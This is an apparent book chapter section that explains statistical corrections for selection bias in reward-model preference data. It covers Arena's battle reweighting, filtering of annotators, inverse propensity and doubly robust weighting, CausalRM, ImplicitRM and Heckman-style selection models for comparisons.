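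A reward model is usually far larger than the digit classifier, which weakens the case for weighting its training loss. But a large reward model still uses the Bradley–Terry form, so when annotators disagree, its ranking depends on the mix of comparisons in the training data. Active learning can change that mix a great deal because it selects comparisons that are hard to predict, and these are often the ones people disagree about. The case for weighting is therefore stronger when tastes vary widely and there are enough judgments to limit overfitting.

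The advice about evaluation is easier to apply here. If a team picks test comparisons because they are hard, the reward model's accuracy on them will understate its accuracy on ordinary comparisons unless the team weights the results.

### Uneven battles on Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called simply Arena, draws some pairs of models more often than others. The rule in *Chatbot Arena* favoured pairs for which one more vote would most reduce uncertainty. For a pair $a$ with $n_a$ votes so far and estimated variance $\hat\Sigma_a$, it was

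$$P(a)\propto\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a}}-\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a+1}}.$$

In a simulation based on real votes, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the pairwise win rates to a set precision, whereas random sampling needed 6,800. The difference was much smaller for the models' overall scores, which took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random sampling.

The researchers compensated for the uneven sampling by dividing each vote's contribution to the loss by the probability of drawing that pair. The fit then estimates the scores that would result if every pair were compared equally often. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, A ranked above B because comparisons with C were only a fifth as common as the others. If the platform had caused this imbalance, giving those comparisons five times the weight would rank B above A again.

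Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a newer version of this scheme from July 2025, which weights battles inversely to how often they appear. The weights made the scores less precise, so more models tied.

Arena shows new and leading models more often, and its April 2026 policy says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. That can't be true if some of those probabilities are zero, unless the Bradley–Terry model is right. Under the same policy, two unreleased models are never paired, and retired models no longer appear in battles. The missing pairs of unreleased models hardly matter, because the leaderboard excludes those models. But votes on retired models stay in the fit, and those models can't be paired with models added since they retired.

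When two models have never been compared directly, their relative ranking depends on transitivity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that if A beats B and B beats C, the Bradley–Terry model infers that A beats C. The predicted win rate can be badly wrong. With the three responses, A beats B 60% of the time and B always beats C. If A and C were never compared, the fit would predict that A beats C practically every time, when the true figure is 60%.

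Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, but the assumption of one score per model fails on Arena's votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* finds that battles between near-copies are more decisive than the models' scores imply. This is another reason for weighting, because a rule that favours close contests will often pair similar models.

Even correct sampling weights account for only the first factor of the propensity. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people compare browser games built by AI coding agents, weights each vote by the inverse probability of its matchup and discards skipped comparisons. If people who prefer one kind of game skip less often, the weights do not correct the resulting bias.

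Arena has also changed which users it asks to compare models. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. These battles involve longer and harder prompts than other battles. Arena noticed that models from the same organisation as the one used earlier in the chat had an advantage, so it added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit to account for this.

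Whether the correction is appropriate depends on the cause. A new response may read better when it continues in the style of the previous ones, and then the correction makes sense. But some users may have been chatting with that organisation's model because they like its style, in which case the correction removes a real preference from the scores.

### Filters that remove people

Unlike most missing judgments, the platform once had the ones it filtered out. If it keeps a copy, it can fit the reward model with and without them to see what the filter changed.

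Some filters depend only on the text. In July 2025 Arena tightened its limit on the votes it uses for the most frequently repeated prompts, and the limit now removes about 10% of all votes. The limit changes the mix of prompts, which is part of the target, but shouldn't change the split of verdicts on any one prompt.

Filters that depend on the verdicts are riskier. In September 2025 Arena began removing users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, to exclude people who vote arbitrarily. *Chatbot Arena* had described one such test, which checks how unusual a user's votes are compared with earlier votes on the same pairs. The researchers tried it on 25 users they had hand-picked for meaningless or repetitive prompts and 25 normal users. At one setting it flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second.

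A sincere person with unusual taste could fail the same test. For example, someone who votes 20 times for the second-listed model, each time on a pair where only 20% of earlier voters chose it, would be flagged at that setting. The trial doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the anomalous users for their odd prompts and not for unusual but genuine tastes.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing very few votes can change which language models rank at the top, so even a small filter can matter, depending on which votes it removes.

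The best evidence on filtering annotators comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a complete data set in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were deliberately borderline, so a majority label could flip easily. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) then examined what happens when inconsistent annotators are left out.

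They first had three language models sort the prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and theme with at least five rated prompts, they computed

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of equally many of their ratings, drawn at random}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings varied as much within a theme as across the whole set. The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio. They then repeatedly drew five people from the full group, the consistent half or the inconsistent half, and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50.

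Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points. Both figures probably overstate the effect. The 13.19 points are the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the annotators, so removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6. In their appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) flip when only consistent annotators vote, and another 11 flip when only inconsistent annotators vote. Together they make 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the 18.6% figure comes from.

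The filter may remove noise. Some ratings were erratic. For example, one person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so the filter would not have removed an easily recognisable group. Random clicking could also explain part of the gap in means, because it averages about 50 and would pull the inconsistent half down if the consistent half averages well above that.

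The filter may instead remove people who share an opinion. More inconsistent annotators tended to find the prompts less harmful (a correlation of $-0.65$). If their leniency is sincere, leaving them out makes the ratings stricter than the population's views. The weak link with traits doesn't rule this out, because people can share an opinion without sharing an age group or a political party.

The measure itself gives some reason to take the second reading seriously, because people score worse on it when they distinguish between mild and severe requests on the same theme. Someone who rates the five prompts in every theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of severity, gets a ratio of about 1.2, slightly worse than the 1 expected from random clicking. Someone who rates every privacy prompt 40 and every self-harm prompt 95 gets 0, the best possible score.

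Repeated items would separate the two readings better, because a careful annotator, unlike a random clicker, should rate an item much the same way twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, a 5% repetition rate adds \$250 to a \$5,000 budget. They leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

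## Weighting judgments by how likely they were to be given

Arena can divide each vote by the probability of drawing that pair of models because its own software sets that probability. Nobody sets the probability that an annotator will answer, but an analyst who can estimate it can weight judgments in the same way, so that someone who answered despite being unlikely to also represents similar people who didn't. Survey statisticians have long used this technique, called inverse propensity weighting, and researchers now apply it to reward models.

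### From propensities to weights

Number the cells of the grid that the target covers from 1 to $N$, so that each $i$ is one person paired with one comparison. Let $\ell_i(r)$ be the Bradley–Terry loss of a reward function $r$ on judgment $i$, which is $-\log\sigma$ of the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. If every judgment had arrived, training would minimise

$$R(r)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(r).$$

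Ordinary training averages over the observed judgments only, so people who answer readily have more influence than the target gives them. Write $s_i$ for the propensity of judgment $i$. The weighted loss is

$$\hat R_{\text{IPW}}(r)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S_i}{s_i}\,\ell_i(r).$$

Missing judgments drop out because $S_i=0$. Since $S_i$ equals 1 with probability $s_i$, the ratio $S_i/s_i$ averages 1, and the expected value of the sum is $R(r)$. This argument requires the propensities to be correct and above zero, but it still holds if people don't decide independently, such as when friends tend to answer together.

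In the earlier example of two equal groups, 40% of the first group volunteer and 90% prefer response A, while 10% of the second group volunteer and 30% prefer A. With 1,000 people in each group, the platform receives 400 judgments from the first group, 360 of them for A, and 100 from the second, 30 of them for A. The raw share for A is 390 out of 500, or 0.78. Dividing each judgment by its group's propensity gives it a weight of 2.5 in the first group and 10 in the second. The weighted count for A is then $360\times2.5+30\times10=1{,}200$ out of 2,000 people, which is the true share of 0.60. The learned reward gap falls from 1.27 to the correct 0.41.

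The weights depend on group membership, so weighting is one way to use a recorded trait, such as age, when training a reward model that takes only text as input.

The plain weighted estimate has an awkward property. If everyone preferred A and 120 people from the second group happened to volunteer instead of 100, the weights would add up to 2,200 and the estimated share for A would be 110%. The self-normalised version avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$:

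$$\hat R_{\text{SN}}(r)=\frac{\sum_i S_i\,\ell_i(r)/s_i}{\sum_i S_i/s_i}.$$

It has a small bias in small samples but usually varies less from one sample to the next. It also depends only on the ratios between propensities, so a platform that doesn't know how many people declined to answer can use population shares instead. The first group makes up half of the population and 80% of the volunteers, so its weight is $0.5/0.8=0.625$. The second group's weight is $0.5/0.2=2.5$, which gives the same one-to-four ratio as before. The same reward function has the lowest loss under both versions, because the denominator doesn't depend on $r$, but the choice between them matters when a team wants to know the loss or accuracy itself.

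### What the weights cost

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because a few people can decide the result. Survey statisticians summarise the cost with the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted judgments that would be as precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of observed judgment $i$. In the two-group example, the formula gives an effective sample size of $2{,}000^2/12{,}500=320$, or 64% of the 500 judgments. This is a modest loss of precision in exchange for removing an error of 18 percentage points.

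Weighted estimates become much less precise when one group hardly ever answers. If only 1% of the second group volunteered, ten people would each have a weight of 100, and the 410 judgments would have an effective sample size of 39. If one of those ten people changed their mind, the estimated share could move by 5 percentage points.

Analysts often limit large weights by raising very small propensities to a set minimum. With a minimum of 0.05, the ten people would have a weight of 20 each. The effective sample size would rise to about 220, but the expected share for A would be 0.80. That is better than the 0.89 in the raw data but still far from 0.60.

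Farquhar and colleagues' results for active learning suggest that weights may also have little effect on a large reward model. When each comparison has only one judgment, a sufficiently flexible model can fit every judgment regardless of its weight. Weighting matters more when the same few parameters have to fit judgments from people who disagree, or when training stops before the model has memorised its data.

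### Adding predictions for the missing judgments

In practice the analyst has estimated propensities $\hat s_i$, not the true ones. The expected error of the plain weighted loss is then

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{s_i}{\hat s_i}-1\right)\ell_i(r).$$

The doubly robust method reduces this error by predicting the missing judgments. A second model uses recorded information to estimate the probability $q_i$ that the annotator would prefer $y_1$. With $\Delta_i=r(x_i,y_{1,i})-r(x_i,y_{2,i})$, the predicted loss is

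$$\hat\ell_i(r)=-q_i\log\sigma(\Delta_i)-(1-q_i)\log\sigma(-\Delta_i).$$

The method starts with this prediction in every cell, observed or not. Where a judgment did arrive, it adds the prediction's error, weighted by the inverse propensity:

$$\hat R_{\text{DR}}(r)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat\ell_i(r)+\frac{S_i}{\hat s_i}\big(\ell_i(r)-\hat\ell_i(r)\big)\right].$$

Taking expected values over $S_i$ leaves an error of

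$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{s_i}{\hat s_i}-1\right)\big(\ell_i(r)-\hat\ell_i(r)\big).$$

Each term is now a product of two errors. The total is zero if the propensities are right, and it averages out to zero if the predictions are right on average for people with the same recorded information. The estimator is called "doubly robust" because either condition is enough.

Suppose an analyst estimates the share of people who prefer A across the same two groups, where the true share is 0.60. The analyst has the correct figures for the first group but assumes that 20% of the second group volunteer and that half of them prefer A, when the true figures are 10% and 30%. Self-normalised weighting alone gives 0.70, as does averaging the predictions alone. The doubly robust estimate is 0.65, which halves the error. Correcting either mistake would make it exactly 0.60.

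When both models are wrong, combining them can also be less accurate than using one alone. If the analyst put the second group's volunteering rate at 2% instead, the doubly robust estimate would be 0.20. Self-normalised weighting would give 0.40, and the uncorrected 0.78 would be closer to the truth than either. Underestimating the propensity inflates the weight, which here multiplies the error in the predictions.

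### When the verdict affects who answers

Both methods fail if the verdict affects whether people answer and the weights depend only on recorded features. In the earlier comparison between a flattering response and a plain one, people are evenly split, but 16.5% of those who prefer the flattering response submit a judgment, compared with 10% of those who prefer the plain one. Overall, 13.25% of people answer. An analyst with perfect logs can estimate this propensity exactly, and gives every judgment on the comparison the same weight of about 7.5. The comparison then has the right total weight relative to others, but 62% of its judgments still favour the flattering response.

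The doubly robust method doesn't help, because a prediction model trained on the submitted judgments also predicts 62%. Its predictions match those judgments on average, so the correction term is zero.

Weighting would still work if the propensities took the verdict into account. Judgments for flattery would then need a weight of $1/0.165$, about 6.1, and judgments against it a weight of 10. Applying these weights is easy because the analyst knows the verdict of every judgment that needs one, but estimating them is difficult because a log of who answered doesn't include the verdicts of those who didn't. Unrecorded traits that affect both answering and preference cause the same problem, even when the propensities given the record are exact.

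### Films, songs and coats

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought inverse propensity weighting to recommender systems. Earlier work, such as Marlin and Zemel's, had modelled the ratings together with which ones were missing. Schnabel's team estimated the propensities separately, so the same weights could be used in almost any rating model.

They first tested whether weighting measures accuracy correctly, which required a complete grid of ratings. They used matrix factorization to fill in the gaps in a set of 100,000 film ratings, then shifted the values to match the low ratings people had given to randomly chosen songs. Next, they hid about 95% of the grid. Ratings of four and five stars were the most likely to stay visible, and each star below four divided that chance by four, so a four-star rating was 64 times as likely to stay visible as a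 one-star rating.

Two of the deliberately flawed predictors they tested show why this matters. Both predict most ratings perfectly and make equally many mistakes, but one predicts five stars for some films that deserve one, and the other predicts five stars for some that deserve four. These are the average errors, in stars, when the propensities are known:

| Mistake | True error | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
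|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts five stars instead of one | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Predicts five stars instead of four | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The worse predictor scores better on the unweighted estimate because nearly all of its mistakes are on unobserved ratings. Self-normalising made some estimates vary less across trials. For a predictor that reduced every rating to three or four stars, the standard deviation fell from 0.015 to 0.005.

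The researchers also estimated the propensities from smaller and smaller random samples, which made them less reliable. Weighting still estimated accuracy at least as well as the unweighted average at every sample size. But the simulated propensities depended only on the star rating, as their estimation method assumes, so the test covers errors from small samples and not errors from that assumption being wrong.

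Schnabel and colleagues' first test on real selection used the LaunchCast ratings. They estimated a propensity for each star value with the rule Marlin and Zemel had used for their five coins, taking 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, as the random sample. They then divided each volunteered rating's loss by its propensity and trained an ordinary matrix factorization.

They also weighted the held-out ratings when choosing the model's settings. Selection bias had favoured the wrong model in Marlin's experiments, and this weighting prevents that if the propensities are right.

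The researchers collected the second data set themselves. They asked 290 workers on Mechanical Turk to browse an online shop with 300 coats and find the one they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 that the researchers picked at random. For the coats, the researchers estimated propensities without using any ratings of randomly picked coats. They used logistic regression on recorded features such as the worker's age group and interest in fashion, the coat's colour, and whether the shop promoted it.

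On random items, the prediction errors were:

| | Songs: mean absolute error | Songs: mean squared error | Coats: mean absolute error | Coats: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted factorization | 1.154 | 1.891 | 0.920 | 1.202 |
| Weighted factorization | 0.810 | 0.989 | 0.860 | 1.093 |

Weighting cut the mean absolute error by 30% for songs and by 7% for coats. On songs, it came close to Marlin and Zemel's best model, which had a lower absolute error (0.770) but a higher squared error (1.115). A more recent model that learned the missingness pattern jointly with the ratings did no better on songs than the unweighted factorization.

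The larger gain for songs is probably due in large part to the 2,700 random ratings, which showed how rarely listeners love a song they didn't choose, information the unweighted model lacked. The coat data better show what weighting can do with recorded features alone, although the two data sets also differ in other ways, such as how strong the selection was.

Even the song result may overstate how much weighting would help reward models, because part of the gain may come from lowering every prediction. In Li's later tests, which scored only the order of songs, weighting barely helped.

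### Weighting clicks and upvotes

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies propensity weights to feedback from ordinary use, such as clicks, copies and upvotes. The method has one step to address mistaken feedback and another to address users' greater tendency to give feedback on responses they feel strongly about.

The first step replaces the ordinary loss with one that allows for mistakes. A standard way to build such a loss uses two error rates: $\rho_1$, the probability that the data show a dislike when the user liked the response, and $\rho_0$, the probability of the opposite mistake. If $\ell(1)$ is the loss for a like and $\ell(0)$ the loss for a dislike, a recorded like contributes

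$$\tilde\ell(1)=\frac{(1-\rho_0)\,\ell(1)-\rho_1\,\ell(0)}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1},$$

and a recorded dislike contributes the same expression with the roles of 0 and 1 exchanged. On average, the mistakes then cancel. With both error rates at 10%, a recorded like contributes $1.125\,\ell(1)-0.125\,\ell(0)$. If 60% of users like a response, 58% of the recorded feedback will be positive, and the corrected loss brings the estimate back to 60%.

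The second step weights each item of feedback by the inverse of its estimated propensity. Put together, the two steps amount to a loss of the form

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S_i}{\hat s_i}\,\tilde\ell_i(r).$$

This loss is unbiased if both the error rates and the propensities are right. *CausalRM* defines the propensity as the probability that a user gives feedback on a given response. Weighting by it corrects for some responses attracting more feedback than others. But if two users read the same response and the one who loved it is more likely to click, both still have the same propensity, so the weights do not remove the excess praise. The claim that weighting eliminates the bias therefore holds only if, for a given response, whether users like it is unrelated to whether they give feedback. That is a strong assumption about users who respond mostly when they feel strongly.

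The main results are gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, which test whether a language model behaves safely when users make harmful requests. Safer behaviour is useful, but it is weak evidence about the preferences of users who gave no feedback.

Error rates can also vary with the text. People may click more carelessly on long answers than on short ones, and a correction that uses one error rate for all responses would then be wrong for both. *CleanRM* (2026) estimates a separate error rate for each prompt and response, and calibrates these estimates with a small set of clean judgments. The method works on scores for single responses and has not yet been extended to comparisons.

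### Sorting silence into likes and dislikes

A copy button poses a harder problem than a thumbs rating because it has no option for recording dislike. Users who dislike a response don't copy it, but neither do many users who like it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called ImplicitRM for this kind of data.

Let $L=1$ if the user likes the response and $T=1$ if the user is disposed to act on such a response. The data contain a copy, $C=1$, only when both are true, so $C=L\times T$. This gives four groups, of which the log identifies only one:

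| Group | Likes the response ($L$) | Disposed to act ($T$) | Copy in the log ($C$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who asks for the planets in order may copy a correct list into a document, which puts that response in the first group. Someone who feels overwhelmed at work may get good advice, feel better and close the chat, which puts the response in the third.

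The method trains two small neural networks on top of a frozen language model. Given the text $x$, one outputs $p(x)$, the estimated probability of liking the response, and will later serve as the reward model. The other outputs $a(x)$, the estimated probability of being disposed to act. A copied response belongs to the first group for certain. For an uncopied one, Bayes' rule divides the response among the other three groups, apart from a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable:

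$$\phi_{\text{NA}}=\frac{(1-p)\,a}{1-pa},\qquad \phi_{\text{PP}}=\frac{p\,(1-a)}{1-pa},\qquad \phi_{\text{NP}}=\frac{(1-p)(1-a)}{1-pa}.$$

Suppose the networks currently estimate that half of users like a piece of advice and a fifth are disposed to copy such advice. An uncopied response then counts as 44% liked. If 90% were disposed to copy, it would count as only 9% liked.

These shares become the labels for two losses. In the first, which trains the liking network, positive responses pull $p$ up and negative ones pull it down:

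$$\mathcal L_{\text{like}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[(\phi_{\text{PA}}+\phi_{\text{PP}})\log p(x_i)+(\phi_{\text{NA}}+\phi_{\text{NP}})\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

The second trains the action network in the same way, on active and passive responses:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{act}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[(\phi_{\text{PA}}+\phi_{\text{NA}})\log a(x_i)+(\phi_{\text{PP}}+\phi_{\text{NP}})\log\big(1-a(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

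Every $\phi$ in these formulas refers to response $i$, and $\phi_{\text{PA}}$ is 1 for a copied response and 0 otherwise. Training alternates between recalculating the shares and updating the networks, much as in Marlin and Zemel's fitting procedure.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three data sets that already contained full ratings, so that they could hide some and check the answers. HelpSteer has ratings of helpfulness. In UltraFeedback, the language model GPT-4 rated responses from other models. PKU-SafeRLHF grades how harmful a response is. They split each rating at its median into liked and disliked. The scores below are $R^2$ on fully labelled test data, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average:

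| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: no copy means disliked | 0.1179 | 0.1459 | 0.5535 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.0552 | 0.1476 | 0.5914 |
| Doubly robust | 0.1030 | 0.2305 | 0.5011 |
| Best other method | 0.2794 | 0.4752 | 0.7540 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.3114 | 0.5207 | 0.7872 |

By $R^2$, plain weighting did worse than the naive model on HelpSteer, and the doubly robust method did worse on both HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. By mean absolute error, plain weighting beat the naive model on HelpSteer, and the doubly robust method beat it on PKU-SafeRLHF. But confident predictions score better on mean absolute error even when they overstate the true probability, so $R^2$ is the better measure.

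These poor scores are weak evidence against weighting in general. To apply it here, the researchers had to label every uncopied response as disliked, and weighting can't correct a wrong label. Comparisons avoid this problem because each one identifies a loser as well as a winner, and the platform can log skipped pairs separately.

ImplicitRM's rewards also led to safer language models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with them gave safe responses to 88% of the prompts in WildGuardMix, compared with 77% when trained with the naive rewards. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, graded the responses.

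### What a copy can reveal

Wang and colleagues prove that their liking loss is unbiased if the estimated group shares equal the true ones. That condition is demanding because the responses users copy and the responses they like but don't copy together make up all the responses they like. Anyone who knew the true group shares would therefore already know what the reward model is supposed to learn.

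The theorem would still be useful if the networks could learn the true shares from the data, but a log of copies determines only how often users copy each kind of response, which is the product $p(x)\,a(x)$. For example, users might copy a list 30% of the time and a prose answer to the same question 10% of the time. They may like each answer 60% of the time, but copy half of the lists they like and only a sixth of the prose. Or they may like the list 60% of the time and the prose 20%, and copy half of everything they like. The logs would be identical, but the two answers get equal rewards in the first case, while the list gets a much higher reward in the second.

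The training procedure alone cannot distinguish between the two accounts. If the two estimates for a text multiply to the true copy rate, another round of sorting and refitting leaves both unchanged, whatever their individual values. The losses are also symmetric, so swapping the liking network and the action network gives an equally good fit, even though they represent different things. The outcome therefore depends on the networks' starting values and on how they generalise from one text to another.

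Real differences between texts can help if something else is known. For example, if users were certain to like some responses, the copy rate of those responses would show how often users act, at least for that type of text. Wang and colleagues assume only that liking and acting are unrelated once the text is known, which isn't enough to separate how often users like a response from how often they act.

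Their experiments could not reveal the problem because they simulated who acts. A simulated user always acts on a liked response and acts on a disliked one half of the time. The researchers then hid or restored copies of liked responses at random until copies covered a chosen share of them. Acting on a disliked response leaves no trace, so every liked response, whether a poem or a list of planets, was equally likely to appear as a copy. The simulation therefore left out the differences between kinds of response that had motivated the method.

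When the chance of copying a liked response is constant, the copy rate already ranks responses correctly, and a method can raise $R^2$ just by predicting higher values. Suppose everyone likes half of the responses, nobody likes the rest, and users copy half of what they like. The naive model predicts 0.5 for the liked responses and 0 for the others, for an $R^2$ of 0.50. If the two networks start from identical values, they stay identical and both end up predicting the square root of the copy rate, which is 0.71 for the liked responses. The $R^2$ rises to 0.83, although the ranking is the same and neither network has learned anything about who acts.

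Real networks start from different random values, and the safety results suggest that ImplicitRM changed more than the level of the rewards. Still, the scores can't show that it separated liking from acting. The test in which the researchers froze the action network can't show this either. $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF dropped, which they took as a sign that the readiness to act varies between responses, but a network frozen at a wrong value would hurt the predictions even if the readiness to act were the same for every response.

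The size of the gain also depends on how often users act. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the naive model in $R^2$ was about 0.65 when users copied a tenth of the responses they liked, but only 0.10 when they copied nine tenths. In real products, the rate can be well below a tenth. If users of Meta's chatbot liked half of all messages, they gave hearts to only one in 500 of the messages they liked. At such rates, nearly everything the reward model learns about disliked responses comes from assumptions about what users' silence means.

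## Selection models from econometrics applied to comparisons

Weights based on recorded features fail when the verdict itself, or an unrecorded cause of it, affects who answers. Economists had the same problem with wage data, and in the 1970s they began to model the decision to work, which determines whether a wage is recorded, together with the wage itself. A similar model for preference data would allow people's unrecorded reasons for answering to be correlated with their unrecorded reasons for preferring one response.

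### Heckman's two equations

Suppose an economist wants to know how education affects women's wages but has wage data only for women with jobs. Women with little schooling may mostly take jobs when they get unusually good offers, for reasons that aren't in the data. Their average wage then overstates what other women with the same schooling could earn, so education appears to matter less than it does.

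Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated this bias as the result of leaving a variable out of a regression, and showed how to estimate that variable. His model has two equations:

$$y=x\beta+\varepsilon,\qquad S=1\ \text{ if }\ m+u>0.$$

In the first, $y$ is the wage, $x$ holds recorded traits such as education, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the wage. In the second, $m$ is a woman's readiness to work as predicted from recorded variables, and $u$ is everything else that affects whether she works. Both $\varepsilon$ and $u$ are normally distributed, with standard deviations $\omega$ and 1 and correlation $\rho$. If $\rho=0$, the wages are missing at random (MAR) given the recorded variables.

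Women with a recorded wage have $u>-m$, so their average $u$ is above zero. For a normal distribution, that average is the inverse Mills ratio,

$$\lambda(m)=\frac{\phi(m)}{\Phi(m)},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The ratio is about 0.20 for a group in which 90% of people work, 0.80 if half do and 1.75 if a tenth do. Since $\varepsilon$ rises by $\rho\omega$ on average when $u$ rises by 1, the average recorded wage is

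$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,m,S=1]=x\beta+\rho\,\omega\,\lambda(m).$$

The last term is the missing variable. Heckman's two-step estimator first predicts who works using a probit model, which uses a normal curve to predict a yes-or-no outcome. This gives each working woman a value of $\lambda$. The second step regresses wages on $x$ and $\lambda$, and the coefficient on $\lambda$ estimates $\rho\omega$. To predict the wage of a woman drawn at random from the population, the economist uses $x\beta$ without the $\lambda$ term.

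The method is easy to run incorrectly. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used some form of it. Fewer than a quarter used a probit model in the first step, and only three clearly calculated the inverse Mills ratio. The usual formulas also give standard errors that are 10–30% too small, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

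### The version for comparisons

The second step is a linear regression, but a verdict is a yes-or-no outcome. Bushway and colleagues note that the two-step method has no simple equivalent for such outcomes, although several of the articles they reviewed used the method anyway. *The demand for deductibles in private health insurance* (Van de Ven and van Praag, 1981) gave a version that replaces the wage equation with a second probit. The *heckprobit* command in the statistics package Stata fits both equations at once by maximum likelihood.

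For a comparison, let $d$ be the reward of the first response minus that of the second. An annotator prefers the first response if $d+\varepsilon>0$ and answers if $m+u>0$. Both $\varepsilon$ and $u$ now have a standard deviation of 1. Write $\Phi_2(a,b,\rho)$ for the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$ fall below $a$ and $b$. Each displayed comparison then has three possible outcomes:

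$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{answers, prefers the first})&=\Phi_2(d,\,m,\,\rho),\\
P(\text{answers, prefers the second})&=\Phi_2(-d,\,m,\,-\rho),\\
P(\text{doesn't answer})&=1-\Phi(m).
\end{aligned}
$$

Training would maximise the sum of the logs of these probabilities, so the platform must record the comparisons people skipped. If $\rho=0$, the sum splits into an ordinary reward-model log-likelihood and a separate model of who answers. The reward-model part then differs from Bradley–Terry only in using normal instead of logistic noise, which rescales the rewards. For example, a Bradley–Terry difference of 1 corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.62.

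As a worked example, suppose people are evenly split between two responses ($d=0$), half of them answer ($m=0$), and the correlation is 0.5. For this case there is an exact formula:

$$\Phi_2(0,0,\rho)=\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

With $\rho=0.5$, the probability that a person answers and prefers the first response is $\tfrac14+\tfrac1{12}=\tfrac13$, and the probability that they answer and prefer the second is $\tfrac16$. The submitted judgments therefore favour the first response two to one, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would learn a gap of 0.69 when the true gap is zero.

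For a given correlation, the bias grows as fewer people answer. If 90% answered, 54% of the submitted judgments would favour the first response, compared with 84% if only 10% answered.

### Swapping the responses reverses the correlation

A high $\varepsilon$ always means a high wage in the wage model, but in a comparison it means a liking for whichever response came first. Swapping the two responses changes $d$ to $-d$, $\varepsilon$ to $-\varepsilon$ and therefore $\rho$ to $-\rho$.

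Suppose the two responses in the example are a flattering one and a plain one, and people who prefer flattery are keener to answer. When the flattering response comes first, $\rho=0.5$ and the first response wins two thirds of the submitted judgments. When it comes second, $\rho=-0.5$ and the first response wins one third. If the platform randomises the order and the analyst fits a single $\rho$, the two correlations cancel and the fitted value is zero. The model's estimate is then that 67% of people prefer flattery. It matches the recorded judgments perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

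A constant correlation can describe only people who are more likely to answer when they prefer the response in a particular position. Randomising the order of the responses already removes most of the bias this causes.

To describe selection on content, the correlation has to change sign when the responses swap places. One way is to tie it to the difference in some feature $f$, such as length or flattery:

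$$\rho=\tanh\big(\kappa\,[f(y_1)-f(y_2)]\big).$$

The function $\tanh$ keeps $\rho$ between $-1$ and 1 and reverses its sign when the difference changes sign. With $f=1$ for a flattering response and 0 for a plain one, $\kappa=0.55$ gives the correlations of 0.5 and $-0.5$ in the example. If both responses are flattering, or neither is, the correlation is zero. Stata already estimates the inverse hyperbolic tangent of $\rho$, but as a single number for all observations. A 2022 generalisation of Heckman's model by Bastos, Barreto-Souza and Genton, which Guo and colleagues cite, also lets the selection bias vary between observations.

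The analyst still has to pick the right feature. A correlation that depends on length will miss selection on flattery unless flattering responses also tend to be longer or shorter. The direction of selection may also differ between groups of people. *Nonignorable Nonresponse in Political Surveys* (Bailey, 2024) analyses a 2019 survey in which nonresponse may have made support for Donald Trump look too low among Democrats and too high among Republicans. Similarly, users who want company might be more likely to give feedback on warm answers than on other answers, while users who want code might be less likely to.

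### Strong feelings on either side

In Heckman's model, the probability that someone answers either rises steadily with $\varepsilon$ or falls steadily with it. But someone who answers only when the choice seems clear is likely to answer when $\varepsilon$ is either very high or very low. If the two responses are equally good, the correlation between $\varepsilon$ and answering is then exactly zero, however strong the selection is.

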